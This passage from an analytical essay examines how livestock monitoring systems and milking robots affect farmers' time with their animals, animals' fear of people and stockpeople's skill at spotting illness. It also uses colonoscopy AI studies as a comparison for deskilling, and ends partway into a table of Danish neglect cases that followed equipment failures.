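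A system like that, with fewer alerts, could still help more cows than one with many alerts if people respond to it. If farmers checked half of its alerts at random, a system that catches 30 percent of sick cows would reach about 15 percent of them, the same share as the tag that catches 71 percent reaches at 21 percent follow-up. If they checked every alert, it would reach twice as many. But if they kept to their old habit of checking one in five, it would reach only 6 percent. The case for fewer alerts therefore depends on how much farmers' behaviour changes, and the Kentucky result about days with 20 or fewer alerts is encouraging but weak evidence of such a change.

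Whether false alerts are few also depends on herd size. Four false alerts per 100 cows per day means 12 a day in a herd of 300 and 40 in a herd of 1,000. Few buyers would work that out from the specificity in a brochure, so *Biosensors in precision livestock farming in dairy production*, a 2026 review, recommends that developers report how many alerts to expect at realistic rates of disease, alongside sensitivity and specificity. It also suggests limiting alerts to events the farmer can act on, ranking them by priority or confidence, and adjusting thresholds with the farmers who use them. Text messages and emails can speed up the response, but they can also worsen alert fatigue if they arrive at the wrong moments.

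Ranking alerts comes closest to what the Dutch farmers were doing themselves, and software could include yield and failed milkings in the ranking without anyone having to remember them. But farmers might never check the lowest-ranked alerts, and the nine mastitis cases among the repeat alerts would probably have ranked low.

Farms can also change what people do rather than the software, for example by adopting written procedures like those in the Cornell trials. In Colorado, following such procedures meant examining well over half the cows, which is hard to keep up on a short-staffed farm at the weekend. In the industry survey in Dairy Herd Management, use of health monitoring in the United States fell by 6 points after a surge in 2025. The magazine presents the drop as part of a story about farmers who have more data than time.

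A fair test of any new alert design would count the sick animals that somebody reached and treated in time. Fewer false alerts or happier users would not be enough. In June 2026, Roelofs and van Knegsel still listed how alerts affect animal outcomes as a topic for future research.

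## Do people spend less time with the animals, and do the animals come to fear them?

Follow-up checks make up only a small part of the time people spend near their animals. On dairy farms, people spend much of that time milking, which a robot takes over. If less contact makes animals warier of people, cows should become warier on farms that switch to milking robots.

### Five farms before and after the robots

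Wildridge, Thomson and colleagues (2020), in *Transitioning from conventional to automatic milking*, looked for this on five Australian dairy farms, four with cows on pasture and one with cows indoors. Before the switch to automatic milking and again a year later, Wildridge spent three days on each farm recording every interaction between the farmers and the cows. She also tested about 70 randomly chosen cows. She walked up to each cow and noted the distance at which it began to move off (the avoidance distance or flight distance). Then she assessed how the same cows reacted when the farm manager quietly moved them through a gate one at a time.

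The farmers spent significantly less time interacting with the cows after milking robots were installed, mostly because they no longer did the milking. But the cows seemed less afraid of people. According to Farmers Weekly's *Cows milked by robots are calmer, research suggests*, the cows' flight distance (how close a person can get before a cow moves away) fell significantly, and they were much less likely to run past the manager at the gate. The calmer cows did not give more milk.

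Wildridge thinks the kind of contact explains this. Cows may not enjoy milking, and the robot takes people out of it. Farmers then appear mainly when they open a fresh strip of pasture or let the cows in to feed, so the cows associate them with good things. The explanation fits the evidence that handling shapes fear, but the study did not test it. Wildridge also told Farmonline, an Australian farming news site, that farmers had to become more vocal to get the calmer cows to move. If that turned into shouting, it could undo some of the gain.

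Five herds is a small sample, and testing many cows in each adds little, because all the cows on a farm went through the same change with the same people. The study also had no control group of farms that kept their parlours over the same year, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the robots and how much from a new layout, a different season or cows that remembered the first test. Wildridge approached the cows herself and knew whether the robots had arrived. DeLaval, which makes milking robots, paid for part of the work. After only a year, most of the cows would have been milked by people before the robots came, and cows that people have never milked may react differently.

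### Herds compared with other herds

Comparisons between farms are less favourable to robots. Ebinghaus, Ivemeyer and Knierim (2018), in *Human and farm influences on dairy cows´ responsiveness towards humans*, tested how cows on 32 German farms responded when a stranger approached them at the feeding place. Nine farms had robots. The others had either fishbone parlours, where cows stand in a slanted row with their hindquarters towards the milker, or tandem parlours, where each cow stands sideways in her own stall and she and the milker can see each other.

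| | Robot (9 farms) | Fishbone parlour (19 farms) | Tandem parlour (4 farms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average avoidance distance | 28 cm | 18 cm | 6 cm |
| Cows that let the stranger touch them | 20% | 28% | 39% |

The robot herds had the worst results on both measures, but neither set of differences is statistically significant. The researchers also rated the cows' body language, from relaxed to fearful, while a person stroked and released them. After allowing for the staff's attitudes, staff turnover and hand-feeding, cows on robot farms looked more fearful than those from tandem parlours but no more fearful than those from fishbone parlours. Even the difference from tandem parlours is uncertain, because there were only four tandem farms.

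In the same study, staff spent a median of 5.3 minutes a day on foot around each cow, including milking, and farms ranged from about 35 seconds to more than half an hour. Where staff spent longer, cows let a stranger come closer (a correlation of −0.47 between minutes and distance). When Ebinghaus and colleagues analysed all the factors together, contact time dropped out of the model, but staff who enjoyed contact with cows or thought it important still had calmer herds on nearly every test. People who like cows probably also spend more time with them, so the study cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of attitude. The sample was also unusual, since 24 of the 32 farms were organic.

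In *L'élevage de précision*, a student named Ganis tried a similar test on 30 cows at each of ten dairy farms in Brittany. Seven farms had milking robots, and the other three had only heat detectors. She saw no link between the equipment and how the cows reacted to her. Five of the six herds with below-average scores were on robot farms, but with robots on seven of the ten farms, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in three.

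Three herds, however, were very fearful, and some of their cows ran from her. One had no robot, but its farmer left heat detection entirely to the sensors and no longer went to see the cows unless he had to. Another belonged to a farmer who had seemed devoted to animals in the interview. Among eight pig farms, the most fearful sows belonged to a man who said he did not care about his relationship with the animals and admitted throwing pigs about when he was an employee. In the four broiler barns she tested, the birds' reactions depended on how tightly the farmer had packed them, not on the equipment.

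The most recent comparison, and the most favourable, is *Does the automation level of a dairy farm affect animal welfare?* by Lavrijsen-Kromwijk, Demba and colleagues. They graded 32 German farms by how much of the milking, feeding, bedding and manure removal was automated, and one trained assessor scored welfare on all of them. Overall scores did not differ, but the more automated farms had a better human-animal relationship and less severe lameness, which the researchers attribute partly to people disturbing the cows less. Newer barns could explain both results. At a field day reported by UC ANR, the University of California's extension service, a farmer said the cows no longer ran from visitors and even came up to lick their jackets. An adviser there had heard from large dairies of less disease and lameness, but warned that these gains could be due to either the robots or the new barns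 built to hold them.

*Human interaction critical for animal welfare on robotic farms* (The Cattle Site, 2023) gives DeLaval's account of its own study of a farm with 6,500 cows and 90 robots. The study found that welfare was broadly similar to that on a conventional farm. This result favours DeLaval, which sells milking robots, and a comparison with one farm can't establish it. The other main finding is less favourable to a company that markets robots as a way to save labour. The researchers had assumed that people matter less on a robotic farm, and were surprised to conclude that they matter just as much and that all staff need training in how to move among the cows.

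None of these studies shows that robots make cows more afraid of people. The one that followed the same farms over time found the opposite. The comparisons between farms gave conflicting results, but their samples were small and the farms differed in many other ways.

### Which contacts go and which stay

Automation removes both pleasant and unpleasant contact with people, so it could plausibly make cows calmer on one farm and warier on another. Hostiou and colleagues, like Tuyttens and colleagues, worry that machines will take over pleasant encounters such as feeding and leave people with vaccination, castration and hoof trimming, so that the animals meet people mainly when something is about to hurt.

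On dairy farms, milking is the first task that automation removes. Gowing (2020) told an Irish conference for dairy farmers that those with milking robots no longer herd the cows to the parlour, milk them or wash down the yard. Instead they check the robot's data, clean and maintain it, answer its alarms and fetch cows that have not come to be milked. Hostiou and colleagues point out that some of the new tasks create better contact, since a farmer who checks the equipment has to walk calmly through the herd several times a day.

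Fetching cows to the robot is a more doubtful form of contact. UW–Madison Extension's *Encouraging voluntary visits in automatic milking systems* reports that farmers estimate that it takes about 50 minutes a day per robot, with a range from 5 to 120, though they often combine it with other work. On one Tennessee farm, 80 percent of the herd needed fetching at least once in seven months, but only 5 percent on any given day. Most cows therefore had no such contact on most days, and when a person did fetch a cow, it was to make her move.

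Health alerts have a similar effect. In the Colorado trial, they more than doubled the number of cows that staff examined. The examinations helped the cows, but that kind of contact does not make an animal trust people.

Feeding may matter more than milking. In the German study, cows looked calmer on farms where staff gave out at least some of the concentrate feed by hand. Hostiou and colleagues cite a comparison in which feeding milk by hand to calves in individual pens took 7.7 minutes per calf per day, against 3.8 minutes with an automatic feeder and group housing. The calves lose about half of their time with a person at an age when they are learning what people are like. However, the relationship between people and animals was better on the automated farms that Lavrijsen-Kromwijk and colleagues studied, some of which had automatic feeding.

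Wildridge's result probably depends on the same point. Four of her five farms grazed their cows, and cows keep associating a farmer with food when the farmer opens a new strip of grass every day. Where a robot milks the cows indoors and another machine pushes up their feed, they lose that daily good experience of the farmer as well.

### The invisible animal

Farmers can describe things that a three-day visit would miss. For *Farmers' representations of the effects of precision livestock farming on human-animal relationships* (2020), Kling-Eveillard, Allain and colleagues interviewed 25 farmers in Brittany, on the farms where Ganis did her tests. Ten kept dairy cows, eight sows and seven broilers. All used some form of PLF, from heat detectors to robots, and nearly all were satisfied with it, mainly because it made the work easier. Some said they now spent more time with their animals, and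 some said less.

Those answers are hard to interpret because many farmers counted looking at an animal's data on the computer as observing the animal. Only five began the day by going to see the animals, while the rest checked the computer and its alerts first. Checking the computer first is not necessarily neglectful, since alerts are a sensible guide to where to go, but it means the software influences which animals farmers look for when they enter the barn.

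When Kling-Eveillard and colleagues asked what makes a good animal, some farmers spoke of the "invisible animal", one that never triggers an alert because it causes no problems. *Robotic milking technologies and renegotiating situated ethical relationships on UK dairy farms* (Holloway, Wilkinson and Bear, 2014) describes how robot manufacturers promote the same idea as "management by exception", in which the farmer deals with the animals flagged in the data. About half of the farmers in Brittany told Ganis that they now knew their problem animals better, but not the others. One dairy farmer said that the less he and the cows saw of each other the better, because a visit meant there was a problem.

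Total hours would not reveal this change in which animals get attention. It works well for sick cows that the system flags but is dangerous for those it misses, because they can go unnoticed. The health systems described earlier missed between a quarter and three quarters of sick animals.

### Three kinds of farmer

Kling-Eveillard and colleagues then sorted the farmers statistically by how they saw their work, their animals and their relationship with them. Three groups emerged:

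- **Five disengaged farmers**, all men. Most found the work unrewarding, said there was no human-animal relationship on their farm and did not enjoy touching or talking to the animals.
- **Thirteen technically minded farmers**, including six of the seven who kept broilers. They liked their independence, the variety of tasks and the technical side of the work.
- **Seven animal-centred farmers**, four of them women, who kept cows or sows. The animals were their main source of satisfaction, and six of the seven enjoyed touching them.

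The groups also differed in what they thought the equipment had done.

| | Disengaged (5) | Technically minded (13) | Animal-centred (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the animals better since the equipment came | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Say the relationship is better | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The animal-centred farmers seem to have gained closeness because they worked at it. Six of them had ways of getting animals used to people or to the machines, compared with 10 of all 25 farmers. Some examples come from Ganis, who does not always say which group a farmer belonged to. Two women sprayed apple juice on the snouts of newly arrived young sows every day to tame them. Two pig farmers gave out part of the ration by hand, although a machine could have done it. A dairy farmer with a robot began walking through the barn twice a day, which he had not done when he had a parlour. Another lingered for five minutes when he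 spread straw, and estimated that sorting cows that knew him took ten minutes when it might otherwise have taken half an hour. Much of this was practical, since calm animals are easier to vaccinate and inseminate. None of the 25 had bought the equipment for the sake of their relationship with the animals.

For the sow farmers, the improvement came partly from a change in the law, not only from the automatic feeders. European rules had required them to move pregnant sows from individual stalls into groups, and the feeders came with the move. All eight thought their relationship with the animals had improved. One said he used to keep the sows in small groups and never went into the pens, but now walked among them and stroked them as he passed.

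The table also exaggerates how much a farmer's outlook matters. Ganis reports that none of the poultry farmers thought they knew their birds better, which is unsurprising, since the equipment in a broiler barn controls the air and weighs birds without tracking individuals. Without the six broiler farmers in the technically minded group, four of the remaining seven felt they knew their animals better. The disengaged farmers' answers also seem inconsistent. Four of the five said there was no relationship on their farm and three said it had improved, so at least two said both.

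These are the impressions only of farmers who had kept the equipment, since nobody interviewed those who had given it up. Still, they count against the idea that the technology by itself determines how farmers relate to their animals. Farmers with the same machine used the freedom it gave them quite differently, and those who already wanted to be near their animals used it to get nearer. The worry is about the other 18, since only seven of the 25 farmers were animal-centred.

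### Attachment through a camera

A barn camera, unlike a collar, shows the animal herself, and a person decides when to look. For *Covalence in Cow-veillance*, Bellet and Morgan (2024) interviewed 15 farmers and spent a week on each of five dairy farms in France and the United Kingdom, with herds of 70 to 1,500 cows. They concluded that cameras deepened farmers' emotional attachment to their cows, although the literature on surveillance had led them to expect that cameras might be a cold means of control.

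Corinne (a pseudonym), a widow with 70 cows, watches them on a screen in bed and finds their company a comfort. She also checks the camera before going to the barn, because the cows know the sound of her car and she doesn't want to disturb them. Several farmers used cameras mostly for calving. A cow usually does better if nobody interferes, and the camera let them watch the birth and go out only if there was a problem, such as the calf's legs pointing the wrong way. They were much less fond of a vaginal probe that signals when calving is near. Cows often expelled it, and Corinne thought it disgusting for them. One farmer's wife resented the cameras because, with the cows on a screen at home, her husband never stopped working.

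Watching through the camera clearly increased these people's attention to the cows, and no alert prompted them to look. But all 15 worked full-time on the farm and spent at least half of each day with the cows in person. The camera added to an existing relationship, and it meant something to them partly because they knew the animals on the screen. The study doesn't show how managers would feel about cows they know only from a screen. It also had no comparison group of farmers without cameras, and it did not test whether the cows were calmer around their owners.

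### Where the saved hours go

Most measurements of time cover all the work on the farm, not just the minutes near animals, and they show that robots save a good deal of it. Gowing gives 25.0 hours of dairy labour per cow per year on conventional farms and 15.8 on farms with robots, or about 4.1 and 2.6 minutes a day. Jette Nantel, in *Labor savings from adopting automated milking systems*, found that time per cow fell by an average of about 38 percent among 50 US producers. About 8 percent of them had saved nothing, and many of those blamed maintenance and repairs. In a Canadian survey of more than 500 farms with robots, described in IAF's *Dairy Farmers Find Multiple Benefits with Robotic Milking*, farmers believed they spent 62 percent less time on milking-related work.

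Farmers seem to spend little of the saved time with their animals. In a French survey that Hostiou and colleagues cite, 84 percent of farmers with robots said they were more available for their families and 28 percent took more weekends off. They also spent about 40 minutes a day at the computer. In Australia, NSW DPIRD's *Automated Milking Systems delivers comparable performance to conventional systems* (2025) lists pasture management as a use for the freed labour. Some farmers spend the extra time among their animals, as in Brittany, but nobody has counted how many.

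Critics such as Tuyttens and colleagues expect farms to use the saved hours to keep more animals or employ fewer staff. Which they choose hardly matters to the individual cow. By Gowing's figures, a farm with 100 cows that switched from conventional to robotic milking would save 920 hours a year. The owner could take them as holiday, dismiss a part-time worker, or add 58 cows and work as many hours as before. In all three cases, the time per cow falls from 25 hours a year to 15.8. Cows get more than that only if someone decides to spend some of the saved hours on them.

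### Do the machines make herds bigger?

Herd size does matter if larger herds weaken the relationship between people and animals in other ways. Tse's *The Adoption of Automatic Milking Systems on Canadian Dairy Farms* found that farms with robots had increased their herds while cutting employees, as the critics predict. But herds have been growing on farms of every kind, and a survey of adopters alone cannot show that theirs grew faster. The Dutch study of sensors discussed earlier compared farms with and without them and found no difference in growth.

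Herd growth and automation probably each contribute to the other. Kling-Eveillard and colleagues cite research showing that larger farms are more likely to adopt PLF, and that farmers with large or growing herds buy it to save time. In the United States, herds had already grown enormously by 2017, and robots are still rare on the California and Wisconsin dairies mentioned earlier, so they cannot have caused most of that growth. They may slow growth in places, since Holloway and colleagues observe that robots help small farms run by one person stay in business.

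A robot could also encourage growth by leaving a farmer with spare capacity. Each one milks 60 to 70 cows, according to *Automatic Milking Systems*, a study of Wisconsin dairies. A farmer with 90 cows therefore needs two, which could milk 120 to 140, and has a loan to repay on both. Adding cows is the obvious way to repay it. In that case the purchase and the expansion are one decision, so a study that covers only the years after the purchase can't easily show which caused the other.

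Workers on some robot farms have very little time for each cow. FutureDairy's *Robotic milking cuts labour, boosts lifestyle* (2014) reports that on five Australian robot farms, one full-time worker, at 50 hours a week, looked after between 100 and 273 cows, compared with a conventional average of 99. At 273 cows, the worker has 11 minutes a week for each, and that has to cover fences, machinery and paperwork as well. Few people could learn to recognise 273 cows in that time. In the German study, cows on farms where staff could tell them apart let a stranger come about 12 cm closer, after allowing for staff attitudes and whether the cows had horns.

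## Do people lose the skill of noticing?

Stockpeople who spend less time with each animal get less practice at telling healthy animals from sick ones. Tuyttens and colleagues expect them to know less about the temperament and quirks of individual animals, and so to miss more problems. Four processes could cause a loss of skill, and showing each one would require different evidence.

### Four processes

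An experienced person's skill can fade through disuse. For example, a herd manager who used to spot sick cows by eye might leave the job to monitoring collars and be worse at it two years later. To show this, researchers would need to test the same people without alerts, before the system is installed and again later. They would also need to compare them with people on farms that didn't buy one, because people get better or worse over two years for many other reasons.

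Someone who starts work on a farm with collars may never acquire the skill of noticing. A before-and-after test would miss this because they have no earlier performance to decline from. Detecting it requires comparing people with equal experience who learned with and without alerts. *Deskilling dilemma*, an opinion article about medical training, similarly distinguishes abilities that weaken with disuse from those that trainees never develop because they see too few ordinary cases.

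Farms may also start to hire different people. Suppose four stockpeople each find 60 percent of the lame cows when asked to look. Two leave, and the owner replaces them with people who are good with software but find only 20 percent. The farm's average drops to 40 percent, although nobody's skill has changed. Tuyttens and colleagues expect a shift towards staff who care more about technology. They also cite research suggesting that interest in animals is a fairly stable trait that training can't easily supply later. Researchers could check for this shift by testing new staff in their first week and comparing their results with those of the people they replaced.

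The skill may instead change into one of reading data and animals together. The Dutch farmers who checked few mastitis alerts, but chose them well, did this by considering the alert list together with clots on the milk filter. Such a person might do worse than before without the alerts and better than before with them. To show this, a study would have to test the same person with and without the alerts, and the person with the alerts would have to outperform the software alone.

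All four processes can lower the share of sick animals that a farm's staff find unaided. The owner therefore can't tell from that share alone whether to give experienced staff more practice, train beginners differently, change whom the farm hires or leave things as they are.

### What is known from farms

For farms, there are mostly warnings that people will lose this skill. Baxter, Reeves and colleagues (2025), like Tuyttens and colleagues, list "down-skilling" of the workforce among the risks. Their Scottish policy brief, *Ethical concerns of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications in livestock farming*, draws on literature searches and their own experience with pigs and sheep. Neither group provides measurements of down-skilling. Apparently nobody has tested how well stockpeople detect problems without alerts, before and after their farm adopted a monitoring system.

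Baxter and colleagues report a complaint from a stock-worker in a trial of cameras for monitoring pigs: "I'm paid to watch the animals, not this [camera]". They count it as a worry about job security. The complaint shows that this worker thought of watching as the job, but it doesn't show whether anyone had become worse at it.

Désire's (2015) interviews with 18 dairy, pig and poultry farmers in the Massif Central in France, reported in *L'Elevage de Précision*, come closer to the question. The equipment had changed how the farmers observed their animals. Some checked the data against what they saw in the barn, while others trusted the tools completely. The first group seems to be developing a skill that combines data with direct observation, while the second group's skill could fade. But Désire did not test how well either group observed animals, and the farmers who check the data may already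 have been better observers before they used the equipment.

Farmers' own impressions can't settle this. The Norwegian sheep farmers in Baxter and colleagues' study felt that technology such as GPS tracking gave them more control and brought them closer to their flocks. They may be right, but such impressions can be far off, as they were for the German dairy farmers who undercounted their lame cows.

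### The Polish endoscopists

Colonoscopy provides a better test, because researchers could look at doctors' results with the software off. The doctor (an endoscopist) guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the live picture. The usual measure of endoscopists' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

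Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the software was introduced, the date of an examination determined whether it was used. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the change with 648 done without the software in the three months after it. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change because the doctors were still getting used to the software.

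The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The table gives the rates by group, and its last row is calculated from the published counts.

| | Before AI | After AI, with the software off |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 endoscopists | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| The 14 men | 25.2% | 22.4% |
| The 5 women | 37.5% | 22.4% |
| Centre with the highest starting rate | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| The other three centres | 24.7% | 20.2% |

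Five women account for most of the fall. If they had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have dropped by about 2 points instead of 6. Without the centre that started highest, the fall is 4.5 points and could be chance (p is about 0.08). Unusually high results tend to move back towards the average even if nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large falls at the best centres.

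The doctors' workload and patients also changed in the same months. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres with room for more patients from the waiting list. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, against 795 in the first. The patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. After adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60, Budzyń and colleagues still found the odds of detecting an adenoma 31 percent lower. They could not adjust for how long each doctor spent looking, because nobody had recorded it. Zhou (2025) singles out this gap in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology. It matters because a doctor with many more patients may well look more quickly.

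When the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, still below the 28.4 percent they found before they had any software. Their own detection may have declined, with AI making up only half of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Comparing them with centres that did not adopt AI would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the study included no such centres.

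Even if the fall is real, it may not be a loss of skill. Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when software was marking the picture, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. That would be a lapse of habit more than of ability, as dairy farmers' trouble noticing lameness seems to be.

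Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the findings more favourably, as skill reallocation, in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. On this reading, doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and put the effort elsewhere, for instance into getting the whole bowel wall into view. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is absent or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that endoscopists start looking for the software's markings instead of for polyps. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as a source of hypotheses and ask for proper trials.

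### Later studies

A study from Japan, by contrast, found no decline in adenoma detection when doctors worked without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The same 53 endoscopists worked with and without it. In the 2,356 examinations without AI that the researchers analysed, doctors who had already found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients improved, and the others stayed about the same.

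This is the most direct counterevidence to the Polish result, because in both studies the doctors switched between working with and without the software. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some harm from the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favourable editorial, also notes that the team included people who had developed the software. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group suggest that skill gained with AI may have carried over to work without it, but say that the studies of deskilling differ too much for definite conclusions.

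In the most careful study so far, from Norway, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies across three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Because the researchers used a national registry, they counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of laboratory-confirmed adenomas.

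| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. For the experienced doctors, the change in odds plausibly lies between 24 percent lower and 12 percent higher, so a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31 percent is unlikely. Three of the experienced doctors found fewer polyps at the end than at the start, and three found more.

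Pedersen and colleagues reconcile the two results by pointing out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any harm may wear off once doctors stop using the software. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on it. Their detection did not rise when they used it, so they had little reason to change how they searched.

Because the studies were designed differently, they apply to different situations on farms. The Polish study is closer to a farm whose sensors break down for a day, where people who normally have help suddenly don't. The Norwegian result is more relevant to a farm that cancels its monitoring subscription. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists only the Polish study as direct evidence of deskilling.

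Colonoscopy is also an imperfect model for a barn. Polyp software marks the image the doctor is examining, so it takes over part of the search. A collar measures something nobody could watch, such as a whole night's rumination, so farmers who buy collars lose no practice in spotting sick cows unless they also give up their walk-throughs. Those who do may lose more practice than the Polish doctors did, because collars run all the time, while the doctors still worked without the software on some days.

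Stockpeople may also have less skill to lose. Detection rates fell by only about 1 and 4 percentage points at the two Polish centres where they were lowest to begin with. Dairy farmers who find perhaps a third of their lame cows also start from a low level. A further drop could be hard to see in the figures, but it would still matter to the cows they missed.

### Can alerts train the eye?

Alerts may also strengthen the skill. An alert sends a person to a cow that looks normal from a distance. Up close, he notices drooping ears and a hollow flank, takes her temperature and finds a fever. After fifty such visits, he may recognise the look from across the barn. For this to work, he has to go and look, and learn whether she was really ill.

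The best support for this comes from a study in Kraków. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI to three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did without AI after training. The AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, against 30.3 percent for the others. The AI-trained group also seems to have spent about a minute longer looking, though 38 percent of the times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think frequent alerts taught the trainees to inspect the bowel in more detail.

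Trainees who remove a growth also learn what it was, because a laboratory examines it. But six people are too few to separate the effect of the training from ordinary differences in talent, however many patients each of them saw. The Norwegian beginners are a useful check. They found more polyps while the software was on, but after allowing for differences in their patients, almost none of the gain remained once it was off, so the software taught them little.

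On farms, alerts may strengthen one skill and weaken another. In the Colorado trial, staff working from alerts got far more practice at examining cows than staff who chose them by eye, and each examination ended with a diagnosis. But they got no practice at picking sick cows out of the pen, because the software did that, and no feedback on the sick cows it missed.

The Oakwood staff who tried to beat the alerts may have found a better way to learn, because they made their own judgement before finding out whether the system had flagged the same cow. This is useful practice if somebody also examines the cow, since the system may be wrong. Many farms offer little such feedback. The Kentucky farmers checked only a minority of their alerts, and where a vet or another worker makes the diagnosis, the person who first saw the cow may never hear the result.

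### A test that would settle it on farms

A good trial would recruit farms that all want the same monitoring system and randomly assign half to install it now and half to wait two years. This avoids comparing farmers who like technology with farmers who don't. Before installation and every six months afterwards, each stockperson would go through the same group of about 100 cows and write down which ones were lame or ill. Trained observers would score the same cows for lameness that day, and a vet would examine them for illness.

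The observers must score blind, without knowing what the stockperson wrote or which farms have the system. Collars would reveal which farms have it, so the cows on the waiting farms would wear inactive ones. Staff would not see alerts for the group on test days or for a few days before. A vet would still receive the alerts and treat any cow that could not wait.

Comparing how well staff spot lameness and post-calving illness could help explain any decline in noticing, because the alerts cover illness but few commercial systems detect lameness. If staff get worse at spotting only illness, the likely cause is disuse of the skill, but if they get worse at spotting both, they are probably just spending less time among the cows.

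The visits should also separate what people can do from what they do on an ordinary day. Before the formal test, a researcher would ask each person, without warning, which cows they were worried about. The researchers would then measure performance both with and without the system, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend for hospitals. The pattern of results would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

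| What has changed | What the results would show on farms with the system |
|---|---|
| Experienced people lose skill through disuse | The same people score lower than before without alerts, and people on waiting farms do not |
| Newcomers never acquire the skill | Experienced staff hold steady, but people who learned with alerts score lower than equally experienced people on waiting farms |
| The farm hires for other skills | Each person's score holds steady, but new staff score lower on arrival than those they replaced |
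| The skill becomes a combined one | Scores with the data rise above both the person's earlier score and the software alone |
| People can still notice but have stopped looking | Scores on the formal test hold steady, but people name fewer sick cows when asked without warning |

Each score would need to count both false alarms and missed cases, because someone who calls every cow lame will miss no lame cows. Two years should be enough to include newcomers, since many dairy farms struggle to keep their workers.

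The trial would have to be fairly large because each farm counts as one observation. If 30 of the 100 cows on a farm are lame and the staff find about a third of them, chance alone shifts that share by about 9 percentage points on any one visit, and the change between two visits by about 12. With a little more variation allowed for real differences between farms, the trial would need about 36 farms in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point drop. That makes 72 farms and, with five visits each, 360 visits. Jensen and colleagues' veterinarians visited 751 German herds, although they did not have to examine cows for illness.

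Repeated testing could also prevent the loss of skill it is meant to measure. Staff who expect a check every six months may keep in practice for that reason alone. The researchers could reduce this effect by withholding the results until the end and by adding some farms that they visit only once, after two years. If staff on those farms do worse than staff on the regularly visited farms, the regular visits were helping people keep the skill.

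## What keeps someone looking when the system is silent or broken?

Skill at spotting sick animals helps only if someone with that skill goes into the barn. On a farm where people go in when they get an alert, two kinds of failure can keep them out. The equipment can break, and the fans stop, the feed doesn't arrive or the tags send no data. Or everything can work as designed while an animal suffers from something that triggers no alert, as happened with 15 to 20 percent of the diagnosed cows in the alert group of the Cornell examination trial. People may notice a breakdown because the barn gets hot or a screen goes blank, but an empty alert list looks the same whether the animals are well or the system has missed something.

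### How breakdowns reach the animals

Tuyttens and colleagues put technical failure first among their twelve threats. Power cuts, software bugs and lost signals can each stop a system. Dust and ammonia in barns damage the hardware, and insects, spiders and rodents get into it or block the sensors. In the extreme case, an electrical fault burns the barn down. Tuyttens and colleagues think a more likely problem is that a farm has no adequate backup plan, especially if it is large and highly automated with few staff.

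How quickly a fault harms the animals depends on what has stopped, and a ventilation failure leaves the least time to act. A 2 kg chicken gives off very roughly 10 watts of heat to the air around it, so 20,000 of them give off about 200 kilowatts. In a closed barn of 1,300 square metres with a 4-metre ceiling, that would heat the air by one degree every half minute, although the walls, the litter and leaking air slow this down a good deal. On a cold night the birds may be safe for some time, but on a hot afternoon somebody probably has to act well within the hour. A broken feeder takes longer to do harm, and a cow whose milking robot has stopped will have a painfully full udder by the next day.

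A failed collar is easier to overlook than a failed fan because it doesn't directly harm the cow. *Biosensors in precision livestock farming in dairy production* lists missing data, drifting sensors, loose attachments and communication failures among the barriers to using such systems on farms. If five tags in a herd of 100 stop sending data, those cows trigger no alerts, so the alert list may get shorter. The farmer will find out only if the software also lists the cows it has no data for. Drift is even harder to catch because the sensor keeps sending plausible readings.

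Tuyttens and colleagues therefore want systems to have alarms for their own faults, such as a lost power supply or internet connection. Such an alarm needs its own battery and a separate connection, since a warning sent over the broken one reaches nobody. Another design sends a message at fixed times while everything works, so that a missing message is the warning, but somebody has to notice that it is missing. Tuyttens and colleagues also recommend emergency generators, suppliers who answer at any hour, and perhaps certification before a product goes on sale.

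### Three Danish barns

All of these remedies depend on farmers dealing with the faults they know about. *Levekår i dansk landbrug* (Andrade, 2012), a study of living conditions in Danish farming, describes three farmers who did not. They were among seven farmers the anthropologist Inger Anneberg interviewed who had been through animal-welfare cases, and in these three cases a technical failure came before the neglect.

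| Farmer | What failed | What else was going on | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a young man alone on a rented pig farm | Technical installations in one barn | Interest on his loans had risen, and he could afford neither repairs nor help | The vet found the pigs on a monthly visit and called the police |
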